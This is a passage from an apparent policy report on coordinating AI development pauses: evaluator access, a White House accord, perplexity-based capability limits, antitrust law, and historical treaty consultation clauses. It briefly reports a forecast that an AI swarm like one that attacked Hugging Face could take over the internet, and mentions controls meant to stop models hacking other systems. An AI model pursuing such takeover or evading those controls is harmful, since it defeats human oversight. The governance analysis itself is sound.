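Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how rivals could do this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the first detailed scheme under which developers would notify each other and pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside auditors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
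3. The other developers receive a notice and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike in any of the clauses between states, the notice here also starts a standstill for the companies that receive it. If D gives notice that its model can design a dangerous virus, a rival two months behind has to stop before its own model can do the same, so D no longer loses its lead by disclosing the danger.

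Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in why a developer would obey.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A rival can carry on |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other developers | Antitrust law |
| Single auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model that the shared auditor tests fails | The auditor must have everyone's trust, and antitrust law may still apply |
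| Legal | The law requires tests and a pause | The legislature must act, and foreign developers may be out of reach |

Under the pausing agreement alone, D might not report a failed test. The single auditor solves this problem because it sees the result at the same time as D. It can also tell the other developers that a pause is necessary without revealing how D's model works.

False alarms would be a serious problem. The test from the earlier example flags 14% of all new models, and about two thirds of those are safe. If the participating companies test 12 models a year between them, they can expect 1.7 flags. With a 30-day pause for each flag, the whole group would stop for about 50 days a year, roughly 34 of them because of a safe model. Requiring a second, independent test before the rivals had to stop would prevent most of these unnecessary pauses, but it would also let the rivals continue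 for a few more days.

A notice could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. A rival that learns D's model has a striking new ability knows the ability is achievable, and may find it easier to develop once the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett still considered the scheme promising, and named antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

### Pacing the frontier

For three years no leading developer proposed anything similar for immediate use, though OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested that developers or governments could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year.

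In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that it was time for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had become much better at building its successors since the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. He was more convincing in arguing that a slowdown makes more sense now than in 2023, when activists first called for one. The models of that time couldn't act or deceive coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

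His plan has three steps. Developers would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was a commitment, and Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would follow. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither endorsed the whole plan.

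For the third step, Amodei ranked four possible agreements by difficulty, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next come tests before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a general slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the speed limit would be harder to verify, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

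### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to gather information that satellites can't provide. Amodei wants each developer to give them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Banks in some countries already work alongside government supervisors in this way.

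In the A-B-C example, an evaluator at D would notice that the model had crossed the threshold at about the same time as D's engineers. That would fix a large part of the problem with self-judged triggers, but the evaluator would also need permission to tell someone outside D. If her contract let her report only to D's management, B and C would be no better informed. If it let her report to A's government, A could no longer claim that it didn't know, though it could still keep the news from B and C.

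Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies had settled their commitments and made them public. A developer that grants an evaluator access can also revoke it. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract of that size will hesitate to publish findings that its client would rather hide. Regulators could avoid this by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the evaluator themselves.

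The promise was already proving hard to keep by early December. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. This can be reasonable, since an evaluator who works at two rivals could carry secrets between them. The more an evaluator can see, the more damage a leak would do, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can fully solve that problem alone.

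### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

The companies promised four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text:

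- "robust internal controls" that monitor models during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and ensures that problems are fixed
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

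The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They said they were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them.

The Accord leaves out most of the eight parts of a clause. Each company owes the duty, but to nobody in particular. There is no trigger or deadline because the controls are supposed to run all the time. The auditors report to the company's board, not to the government or another developer. A company doesn't have to hold back a model that fails an audit, and the text contains no sanction. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

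*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The Accord might still have some legal effect through other laws. American regulators have long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and they could try the same with a published safety promise. Investors can sue over false statements. But "robust" is vague, so a company that has set up a weak control team has probably not said anything false.

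Meta and xAI are the most interesting signatories because they had promised less than Anthropic or OpenAI. The Accord will have made a difference if it leads them to admit an outside auditor for the first time. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than that two weeks before the Accord.

### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first stage of learning from data, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller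 research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is an actual change in behaviour, which most of the earlier promises did not produce, but it is unclear whether it binds the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or will see the day when training starts. The only evidence for the delay is the company's own documents. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in it could bring lawsuits.

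Anthropic is also trying out a short standstill. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait longer, about 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend that period.

A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development proportionally more as progress accelerates, without anyone having to measure how much AI is improving itself. If a developer needs 120 days to build each new generation, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 12% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the 14-day wait adds 47% and the 90-day wait makes the cycle four times as long. These figures are upper limits, because the developer can keep working with its older models during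 the wait.

The exemption for safety work is the obvious loophole. Researchers often use the same experiment to make a model both more reliable and more capable, and Anthropic decides which purpose an experiment serves. An evaluator with full access to the experiments might catch the worst abuses.

The wait was one of five principles that Amodei proposed for a federal law. The others are:

- risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release, and public reports of serious incidents
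- compulsory tests and audits, with a power for the authorities to block training, internal use or release
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities

Two of these mention internal use. The A-B-C clause leaves it out, so the head of a developer has asked for a stricter rule on this point than the invented governments did.

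Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay but considers it far too weak. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. He also quotes Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This is a looser form of the 2023 pledge because it depends on Anthropic changing its belief rather than on safeguards that someone could inspect.

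### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a reply a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first requirement would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

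OpenAI's pause in September illustrates why a developer finds it hard to act alone. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models at a "real competitive cost", and it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability for each next piece. If it gives the whole passage the probability P and the passage has N pieces, then

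perplexity = P^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity is better. Its advantages are that it changes smoothly as models improve and is hard to inflate artificially. OpenAI has promised to publish its results.

A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides the text. Suppose two models both give a passage the probability 2^(−1200). If one divides it into 400 pieces and the other into 300, their perplexities are 2^3, or 8, and 2^4, or 16. They predict the passage equally well, yet a threshold of 10 would separate them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Developers could fix this by measuring uncertainty per letter on the same secret set of texts, but deciding which value is dangerous would be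 harder.

In a statement quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They didn't explain what should happen to a company that breaks the standards or what role governments would have. Amodei's plan covers both points, but it would take effect only if Congress passed it.

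### Why rivals can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and that a good safety reason would probably not be a defense if a court treated the agreement as illegal regardless of its effects.

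The earlier example shows why a joint wait raises suspicion under competition law. Waiting jointly saved D $1.2 billion compared with waiting alone, because its customers had no better product to switch to. As a result, those customers spend a month with older or more expensive products. A cartel also benefits its members by denying customers a better alternative, even if the members cite safety as their reason.

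The Supreme Court considered a safety argument for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. If competition makes buildings dangerous, the remedy has to come from a legislature rather than a private agreement among engineers.

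Authorities have also acted against agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it. A court applying the rule of reason might take that difference into account, but a legal department would not want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

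Existing law protects only part of what developers might want to do together.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research gets the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the authorities, plaintiffs can claim only actual damages instead of three times as much | In general, agreements that restrict the partners' other research |
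| The same act's rules on standards bodies | The body that writes the standards | The companies that take part |
| Justice Department review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Lawsuits by customers or states |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, with a defence against antitrust claims | Anything outside the approved agreement |

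Developers could fund a joint laboratory for alignment research with little antitrust risk. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to invest together in safety, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. It might be able to do the same for AI developers, but the president would have to want a slowdown, and Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's first essay, according to The New Indian Express.

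In a footnote, Amodei asked for coordination "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His objection has some force, because a smaller company would have to follow limits chosen by its larger rivals. Il Foglio similarly argues that a company gains an advantage when the state makes its rivals bear a burden the company has already accepted. A waiver could meet some of these concerns if it covered only pauses triggered by an outside test, required a government official to be present, and expired after a year.

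Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is almost certainly right about the first step, because a company can admit evaluators, delay its own model or disclose what it doesn't understand without agreeing on anything with a rival. Antitrust becomes a problem with the shared standards that OpenAI called for in September, "including regarding when development should slow or stop". If three companies agreed on such a rule in a private meeting, it would be very close to an agreement to pause.

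Even separate announcements carry some antitrust risk. If Anthropic announces a delay and OpenAI responds the same day with a call for common limits, a plaintiff can present the two statements as an offer and an answer. Companies may lawfully follow each other's public moves as long as they don't agree to, but it is hard to distinguish following from agreeing, and customers who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times their losses. AI users filed a lawsuit in September 2026.

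The companies are free to ask Congress together for a law, which would get them further. The Supreme Court has long exempted joint lobbying from the Sherman Act, even when the lobbyists hope to harm a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore campaign together for a compulsory 60-day wait, although agreeing on one between themselves might be a crime. The law would also cover a developer that had refused to join them. It would give the US government power over its own companies, which it would need before it could promise B and C anything.

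## What it shows when a clause is never used

The United States is not known to have asked Japan for prior consultation between 1960 and at least 2018. No company is known to have received help under OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival. Such non-use (the absence of any recorded invocation) has at least six possible explanations, including that the clause is working as intended, so it does not by itself show that a clause doesn't bind.

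| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What it would mean for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| The event never occurred | No covered event and no sign of a plan for one | Nobody has tested it |
| The clause deterred the event | Officials dropped or changed a plan, and their papers name the clause as a reason | It binds in effect |
| The parties settled matters informally | Calls, visits or letters about the event before the decision | It may have helped, or they would have talked anyway |
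| Invoking it cost the invoker too much | A known event, and officials who considered a request and decided against it | It will stay unused until the cost falls |
| The parties read the trigger narrowly | Legal memos or instructions that place the event outside the wording | It binds only within that reading |
| The clause served a domestic audience | Ministers praised it in public while their negotiators avoided definitions, deadlines and checks | Its makers probably never meant it to bind |

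Deterrence is hardest to distinguish from cases where the event would never have happened anyway, because both leave an empty record. Government archives and behaviour close to the trigger can help. If developers began to stop their training runs at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, the rule would clearly be affecting them even if the Commission never received a notice. That effect would not be useful, because a model just under the threshold is about as dangerous as one just over it.

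The explanations also overlap. In Japan's case, a narrow reading of the trigger let both governments avoid a request that neither wanted, and the clause still reassured Japanese voters.

### How much silence can prove

Suppose A has owed B and C a consultation duty for ten years and has never consulted them. B and C consider two possibilities equally likely. Either the clause is alive, and A would consult in 80% of the cases it covers, or it is a dead letter, and A would consult in only 5%. The figures are invented, but they show what B and C should conclude from A's silence:

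| Known events without consultation | Probability that the clause is a dead letter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 99% |

If no covered event occurs in ten years, the lack of consultation doesn't show whether A would honor the clause. Three covered events without consultation would be almost conclusive evidence that A does not honor it, even if all three happened in one month. Both conclusions assume that B and C know about each event and that the clause clearly covers it. A can undermine these assumptions by keeping events secret or disputing the definition.

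The parties to an AI agreement could make an unused clause easier to interpret by recording borderline cases. For example, one party could list every model that came within a factor of two of the threshold, whether or not it thought a duty arose.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each party request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory, and the inspected state has no legal right to refuse. By October 2017, inspectors had made about 6,600 routine visits to sites that governments had declared. But no party had requested a challenge inspection when Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, urged the United States to make the first request.

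Many events could have prompted an inspection. Researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attribute about 98% of them to the government of Bashar al-Assad. The attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, so the prospect of an inspection did not deter Assad, though it may have deterred other governments.

A narrow trigger also doesn't explain why no state has used the clause, since a state needs only "questions" about another's possible non-compliance to request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that the state must first exhaust all means of consultation. The European Union replies that consultation is optional, because the drafters changed "shall make every effort" to consult into "should, whenever possible". The EU has the better argument on the text. Even on the stricter reading, a state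 that wanted an inspection could have consulted for a few weeks and then requested one.

The convention's executive council could have blocked a request as frivolous or abusive only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Eleven of its 41 members could prevent that majority, and Greengarden counted twelve that would probably have supported a request against Syria in 2018.

The remaining explanation is that requesting an inspection can harm the state that asks. It must disclose the information behind its suspicion, which can expose its intelligence sources. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical agents but never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical weapons, thought it may have been reluctant to reveal its intelligence. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Worst of all, the inspectors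 may find nothing, and the accused state can then claim to be innocent.

The procedure makes a false clearance more likely because it gives the accused state time. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can then dispute the boundary of the site for 24 hours at the airport and for another 72 hours at the boundary it has proposed. If the two sides still disagree, the accused state's boundary applies.

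Suppose proving a violation is worth 10 to the state that asks, a false clearance costs it 10, and the diplomatic quarrel costs it 1. If p is the probability that the inspectors find proof, a request pays when

10p > 10(1 − p) + 1, or p > 55%

A government may be 95% sure of a violation but think inspectors have only a 50% chance of reaching the evidence before someone removes it. It then puts p, the chance that an inspection would find the evidence, at about 48% and does not request an inspection.

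In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites instead of requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They aimed 76 of the missiles at the Barzah research centre, where inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the convention five months earlier. Another inspection with the same result would have made the strike harder to defend.

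Greengarden thinks the drawbacks of requesting an inspection were manageable in this case. Phone videos had already made much of the evidence public, several states could have shared the risk of retaliation by asking jointly, and the convention doesn't limit the number of requests. If he is right, the three governments may have preferred a faster and more visible response. Their internal papers would show whether they considered an inspection and why they decided against it. Until those are available, the drawbacks for the requesting state remain the best-supported explanation. Tucker warned that the longer the mechanism goes unused, the more proof other states will expect from whoever uses it first, so these drawbacks may also grow.

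Later disputes have gone through milder procedures. Ukraine told the convention's executive council that its defence ministry had counted more than 10,950 Russian uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and September 2025. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the council to set up an investigation, according to a Reuters story reprinted by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2025).

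In March 2026, five European states asked Russia for clarification under paragraph 4 of Article IX, the article that also provides for challenge inspections. Ukraine (2026) linked their request to findings that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been exposed to a highly toxic substance, epibatidine, in custody. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation with Reference to NV/ODG-802/26* (2026) records that Russia had responded by 13 March. A written response is a small concession, since it doesn't let anyone into a laboratory. States therefore do use Article IX, but they have preferred its least demanding step.

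### Consultation before interference in space

Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (text in ILA American Branch, 2023), a state must consult before any activity in space that it has reason to believe "would cause potentially harmful interference" with the peaceful activities of others. Another state that has reason to believe a planned activity would cause such interference may request consultation.

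The clause grew out of a dispute that led to consultation. In 1961 the US Air Force launched about 75 pounds of copper needles, meant to form a belt that would reflect radio signals. Astronomers and the Soviet Union protested. Listner writes in *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* that the United States agreed to suspend further launches, share its results and consult before similar experiments. A second launch in May 1963 created the belt without harming astronomy. But Listner found that no state had invoked either the duty or the right under Article IX by the winter of 2022.

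On 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. About 2,850 trackable pieces of debris were still in orbit 15 years later, threatening other countries' satellites, so the test met the treaty's condition for consultation on almost any reading. China claimed that it had alerted the United States, Japan and others, but even an advance warning would not have counted as consultation. Japan asked China to confirm the test afterwards, but the right to request consultation covers only planned activities. Western intelligence agencies probably knew that a test was coming, yet their governments didn't request consultation.

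Other countries behaved similarly. In 2008 the United States announced in advance that it would shoot down USA-193, one of its own satellites, and no state asked to be consulted. India did not invoke the duty to consult before its 2019 test, and neither did Russia before it destroyed an old satellite in November 2021.

Governments have left the clause unused largely because invoking it can put them at a disadvantage. If the United States had asked China about the 2007 test, it would have revealed what its intelligence agencies knew. China could later have used the same right to ask about secret American satellites.

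Listner goes further and suggests that decades of consistent silence have created a rule of customary law exempting national security activities. Such a rule requires a general practice among states and their belief that the practice reflects the law. There is good evidence of the practice, but the evidence of the belief is mostly a remark by a retired Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, that Russia had no obligation to warn anyone before testing anti-satellite weapons. Listner calls the rule notional for now.

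States haven't used the clause for civilian activities either, which suggests that his explanation, that they considered military activities exempt, is not the only reason for their silence. Astronomers have complained about SpaceX's Starlink satellites much as they once did about the copper needles, but no government has requested consultation with the United States. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had nearly hit its space station twice. It relied on Article V, which concerns dangers to astronauts, and did not request consultation under Article IX.

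Starlink also has military customers, so it isn't a clean test of the two explanations. But fear of setting a precedent seems a better explanation than a military exemption, because it applies to both civilian and military activity. The low threshold makes that fear reasonable. Almost any launch could "potentially" interfere with something, so a state that accepted one request would find it hard to refuse the next. An AI agreement that required A to consult about any model that could potentially affect B would probably have the same problem.

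### Two uses of the biological weapons clause

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but states have used its complaint procedures. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult each other about problems in applying the convention. Later conferences added a right to request a formal meeting, which is open to all parties and must take place within 60 days. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate.

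Cuba requested the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. In December 1996 its authorities found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, and blamed an American plane that had crossed the island in October. Washington replied that the pilot had released smoke to mark his position for a Cuban airliner below him. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), by the arms-control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, Cuba made its request on 30 June 1997 and the meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August. Some countries, including the United States, had reservations about whether the convention covered insects, but they agreed to listen.

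More than 80 parties attended the Formal Consultative Meeting. They apparently had only the first of the three days for arguments. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate, the United States objected, and the parties took no action. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some parties felt there had not been time to resolve everything, while others thought that merely holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult.

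The chairman, the British ambassador Ian Soutar, said the meeting could not establish a causal link between the flight and the insects, according to a radio report archived by FAS. Twelve states then sent comments. In December he wrote to all parties that no definitive conclusion could be reached, and Cuba did not pursue the matter further.

The Trench describes the process as successful conflict management, though the process did not establish what had happened. That seems fair, because the United States had to answer the accusation in front of dozens of governments and the dispute then subsided. But the duty to consult did not make the United States accept anything it opposed.

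Russia requested the second meeting in June 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of illegal research in Ukrainian laboratories. The meeting ended in September without agreement on whether the allegations had merit, as Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports. On 24 October Russia made the first complaint under Article VI. Russia's draft resolution would have created a commission to investigate and report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

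When the Security Council voted on 2 November, only China joined Russia in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). A resolution needs nine votes, and even with nine, any of the three opponents, including the accused, could have vetoed this one. Some abstaining members were also thinking about later cases. Norway did not want to set a bad precedent for the use of Article VI, and Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation.

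Russia risked much less by invoking the clause than Washington would have by requesting a challenge inspection. Many of the supposedly secret documents Russia presented had been publicly available for years, so it had few sources to protect. The procedure also gave Russia two international audiences for claims that UN officials said they had no evidence to support.

How often a clause is invoked is therefore a poor measure of whether it binds. By that measure, the biological convention would rank above the chemical one, even though inspectors have made thousands of visits under the chemical convention.

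### What the alliance data can show

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also studied large numbers of alliance treaties. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) records the content of military alliances that states signed between 1815 and 2018, according to QoG, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. ATOP treats a promise to consult as a separate kind of obligation, and QoG publishes this information as a yes or no for each country.

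Consultation duties are common in these treaties, often alongside a promise to fight, as in the NATO treaty. But the yes-or-no variable records only whether a state owes a consultation, so a state with ten such duties looks the same as a state with one. It also doesn't show whether anyone consulted, so a NATO member would count as a "yes" both in a year when it invoked Article 4 and in a year when it ignored its allies.

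*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), by Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, found that allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. An earlier estimate was only about a quarter, largely because it counted allies as unreliable when they stayed out of wars that their treaties didn't require them to join. Someone studying consultation clauses could easily make the same mistake by counting a lack of consultation as a breach without checking whether the trigger was met.

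Their figure doesn't measure how often states keep a promise to consult. It covers wars, and a successful consultation may prevent a war and so never enter the sample. Outsiders can also usually see whether an ally fought, but governments often consult in private, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they listened.

Wars are also a biased sample of alliances, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose that allies would keep their promises in 60 of 100 alliances, and that attackers can partly tell which ones. If they attack 5% of those 60 and 30% of the other 40, the record contains 3 reliable alliances and 12 unreliable ones. Allies then appear to keep their promises 20% of the time instead of 60%. A notification or consultation clause that deters the conduct it covers would be missing from the record in the same way.

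Governments also avoid making promises they expect to break, which creates a bias in the other direction. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), a reply to scholars who saw high compliance as evidence that treaties need little enforcement. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier punishments. High compliance may therefore only mean that states have signed shallow treaties.

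Consultation duties can easily be shallow promises. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait costs A $2 billion, while a consultation without a waiting period takes a few days of its diplomats' time. A would probably honour the consultation duty nearly every time, and B and C would learn nothing from that record about whether A would accept the wait.

The argument doesn't show that all consultation duties are shallow. France changed its plans for Lake Lanoux during its talks with Spain, although it didn't need Spain's consent. To measure depth, a researcher would have to know what France would have done without the duty to consult. Compliance rates and lists of unused clauses don't contain that information.

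### The historical cases compared

The table below sorts cases by what happened to the clause. It can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out clauses that states used with some effect, such as NATO's Article 4. The Security Council's 2022 vote doesn't fit any group, since the members considered Russia's complaint and declined to investigate it. The Quebec Agreement appears twice because Britain first gave its consent and later gave up the right to refuse it.

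| Group | Case | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Never invoked | Notes between the United States and Japan, 1960 | A narrow reading of the trigger suited both governments |
| | Challenge inspections (to 2020) | A request could expose intelligence or clear a guilty state |
| | Outer Space Treaty, Article IX (to 2022) | States feared the precedent and wanted to protect secrets |
| | NATO's Athens guidelines, 1962 | No ally has used nuclear weapons |
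| | US-Soviet agreement of 1973, Article IV | The two governments talked through channels they already had |
| | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI judges the trigger and has commercial reasons to consider it unmet |
| Invoked and ignored | Budapest Memorandum | Russia wanted what the memorandum was meant to prevent, and staying away had no set consequence |
| | Treaty of 1975 between Argentina and Uruguay | Uruguay could build first, and the court later only declared a breach |
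| Used as a formality | Quebec Agreement, 1945 | Churchill had no wish to refuse |
| | Biological Weapons Convention, Article V, 1997 and 2022 | The meetings could hear accusations but had no agreed way to investigate them |
| Bargained away | Quebec Agreement, 1948 | Britain valued technical information above a veto it probably couldn't enforce |
| | OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft, 2026 | Both companies gained from terms that didn't depend on a disputed finding |

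## Standstills, outside triggers, shared keys and exit notice

In most of the historical cases, the party that wanted to act also decided whether the duty to consult applied, or it could act first and argue later. Drafters can reduce that discretion with a waiting period that courts enforce, a trigger that someone else declares, chips that need several governments' approval to run, and long notice periods for withdrawal.

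### A wait that courts enforce

Since 1983, European governments have had to show each other certain draft laws before adopting them. The current rule, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015), covers technical requirements for products and rules for online services. According to the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief*, a government sends its draft to the Commission and may not adopt it for three months, while the Commission and the other members examine it.

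The others can send comments, which the government must take into account as far as possible, according to a summary by the European Parliament. If they think the draft may obstruct trade, they can issue a "detailed opinion", which lengthens the wait. NSAI's *EU directive 2015/1535*, a guide from Ireland's standards authority, gives these totals:

| What happens during the first three months | Wait for product rules | Wait for online services |
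|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only comments | 3 months | 3 months |
| A detailed opinion | 6 months | 4 months |
| The Commission plans an EU law on the subject | 12 months | No extension |
| The Commission has already proposed such a law | 12 months | 12 months |

The wait begins only when the Commission has all the relevant information. Under a similar rule, A couldn't start the 30 days with a one-line notice. A government can skip the wait in an emergency, such as an unforeseeable danger to public health, but it must give its reasons, and the Commission can act against misuse. NATO's phrase "time and circumstances permitting" didn't require a government to give reasons or let anyone act against misuse.

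The directive doesn't give anyone a veto, and for its first 13 years the penalty for ignoring it was unclear. The European Court of Justice settled the question in *CIA Security* (1996), ruling that national judges must refuse to apply a rule against individuals if the state failed to notify the Commission of it. CIA Security, a Belgian company, sold an alarm system that the Belgian authorities had not approved. Two competitors said so publicly, CIA sued them, and they asked the Belgian court to stop its sales. Because Belgium had never notified the Commission of the decree that required approval, the competitors couldn't rely on it.

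In *Unilever Italia* (2000), the Court extended this penalty to governments that notify a draft but adopt it during the standstill. Italy had done this with a law on olive-oil labels. A customer then refused to pay Unilever for a delivery because the labels broke the new law. The Court held that the Italian judge had to disregard the law.

Under *CIA Security*, any company with money at stake can raise a government's failure to notify a rule in an ordinary lawsuit, without waiting for another government to complain. The judge has no discretion to overlook the breach for the sake of good relations, and the government cannot enforce the rule. By contrast, after Uruguay authorised its pulp mills too early, Argentina needed almost four years and an international court to obtain a declaration that Uruguay had been wrong.

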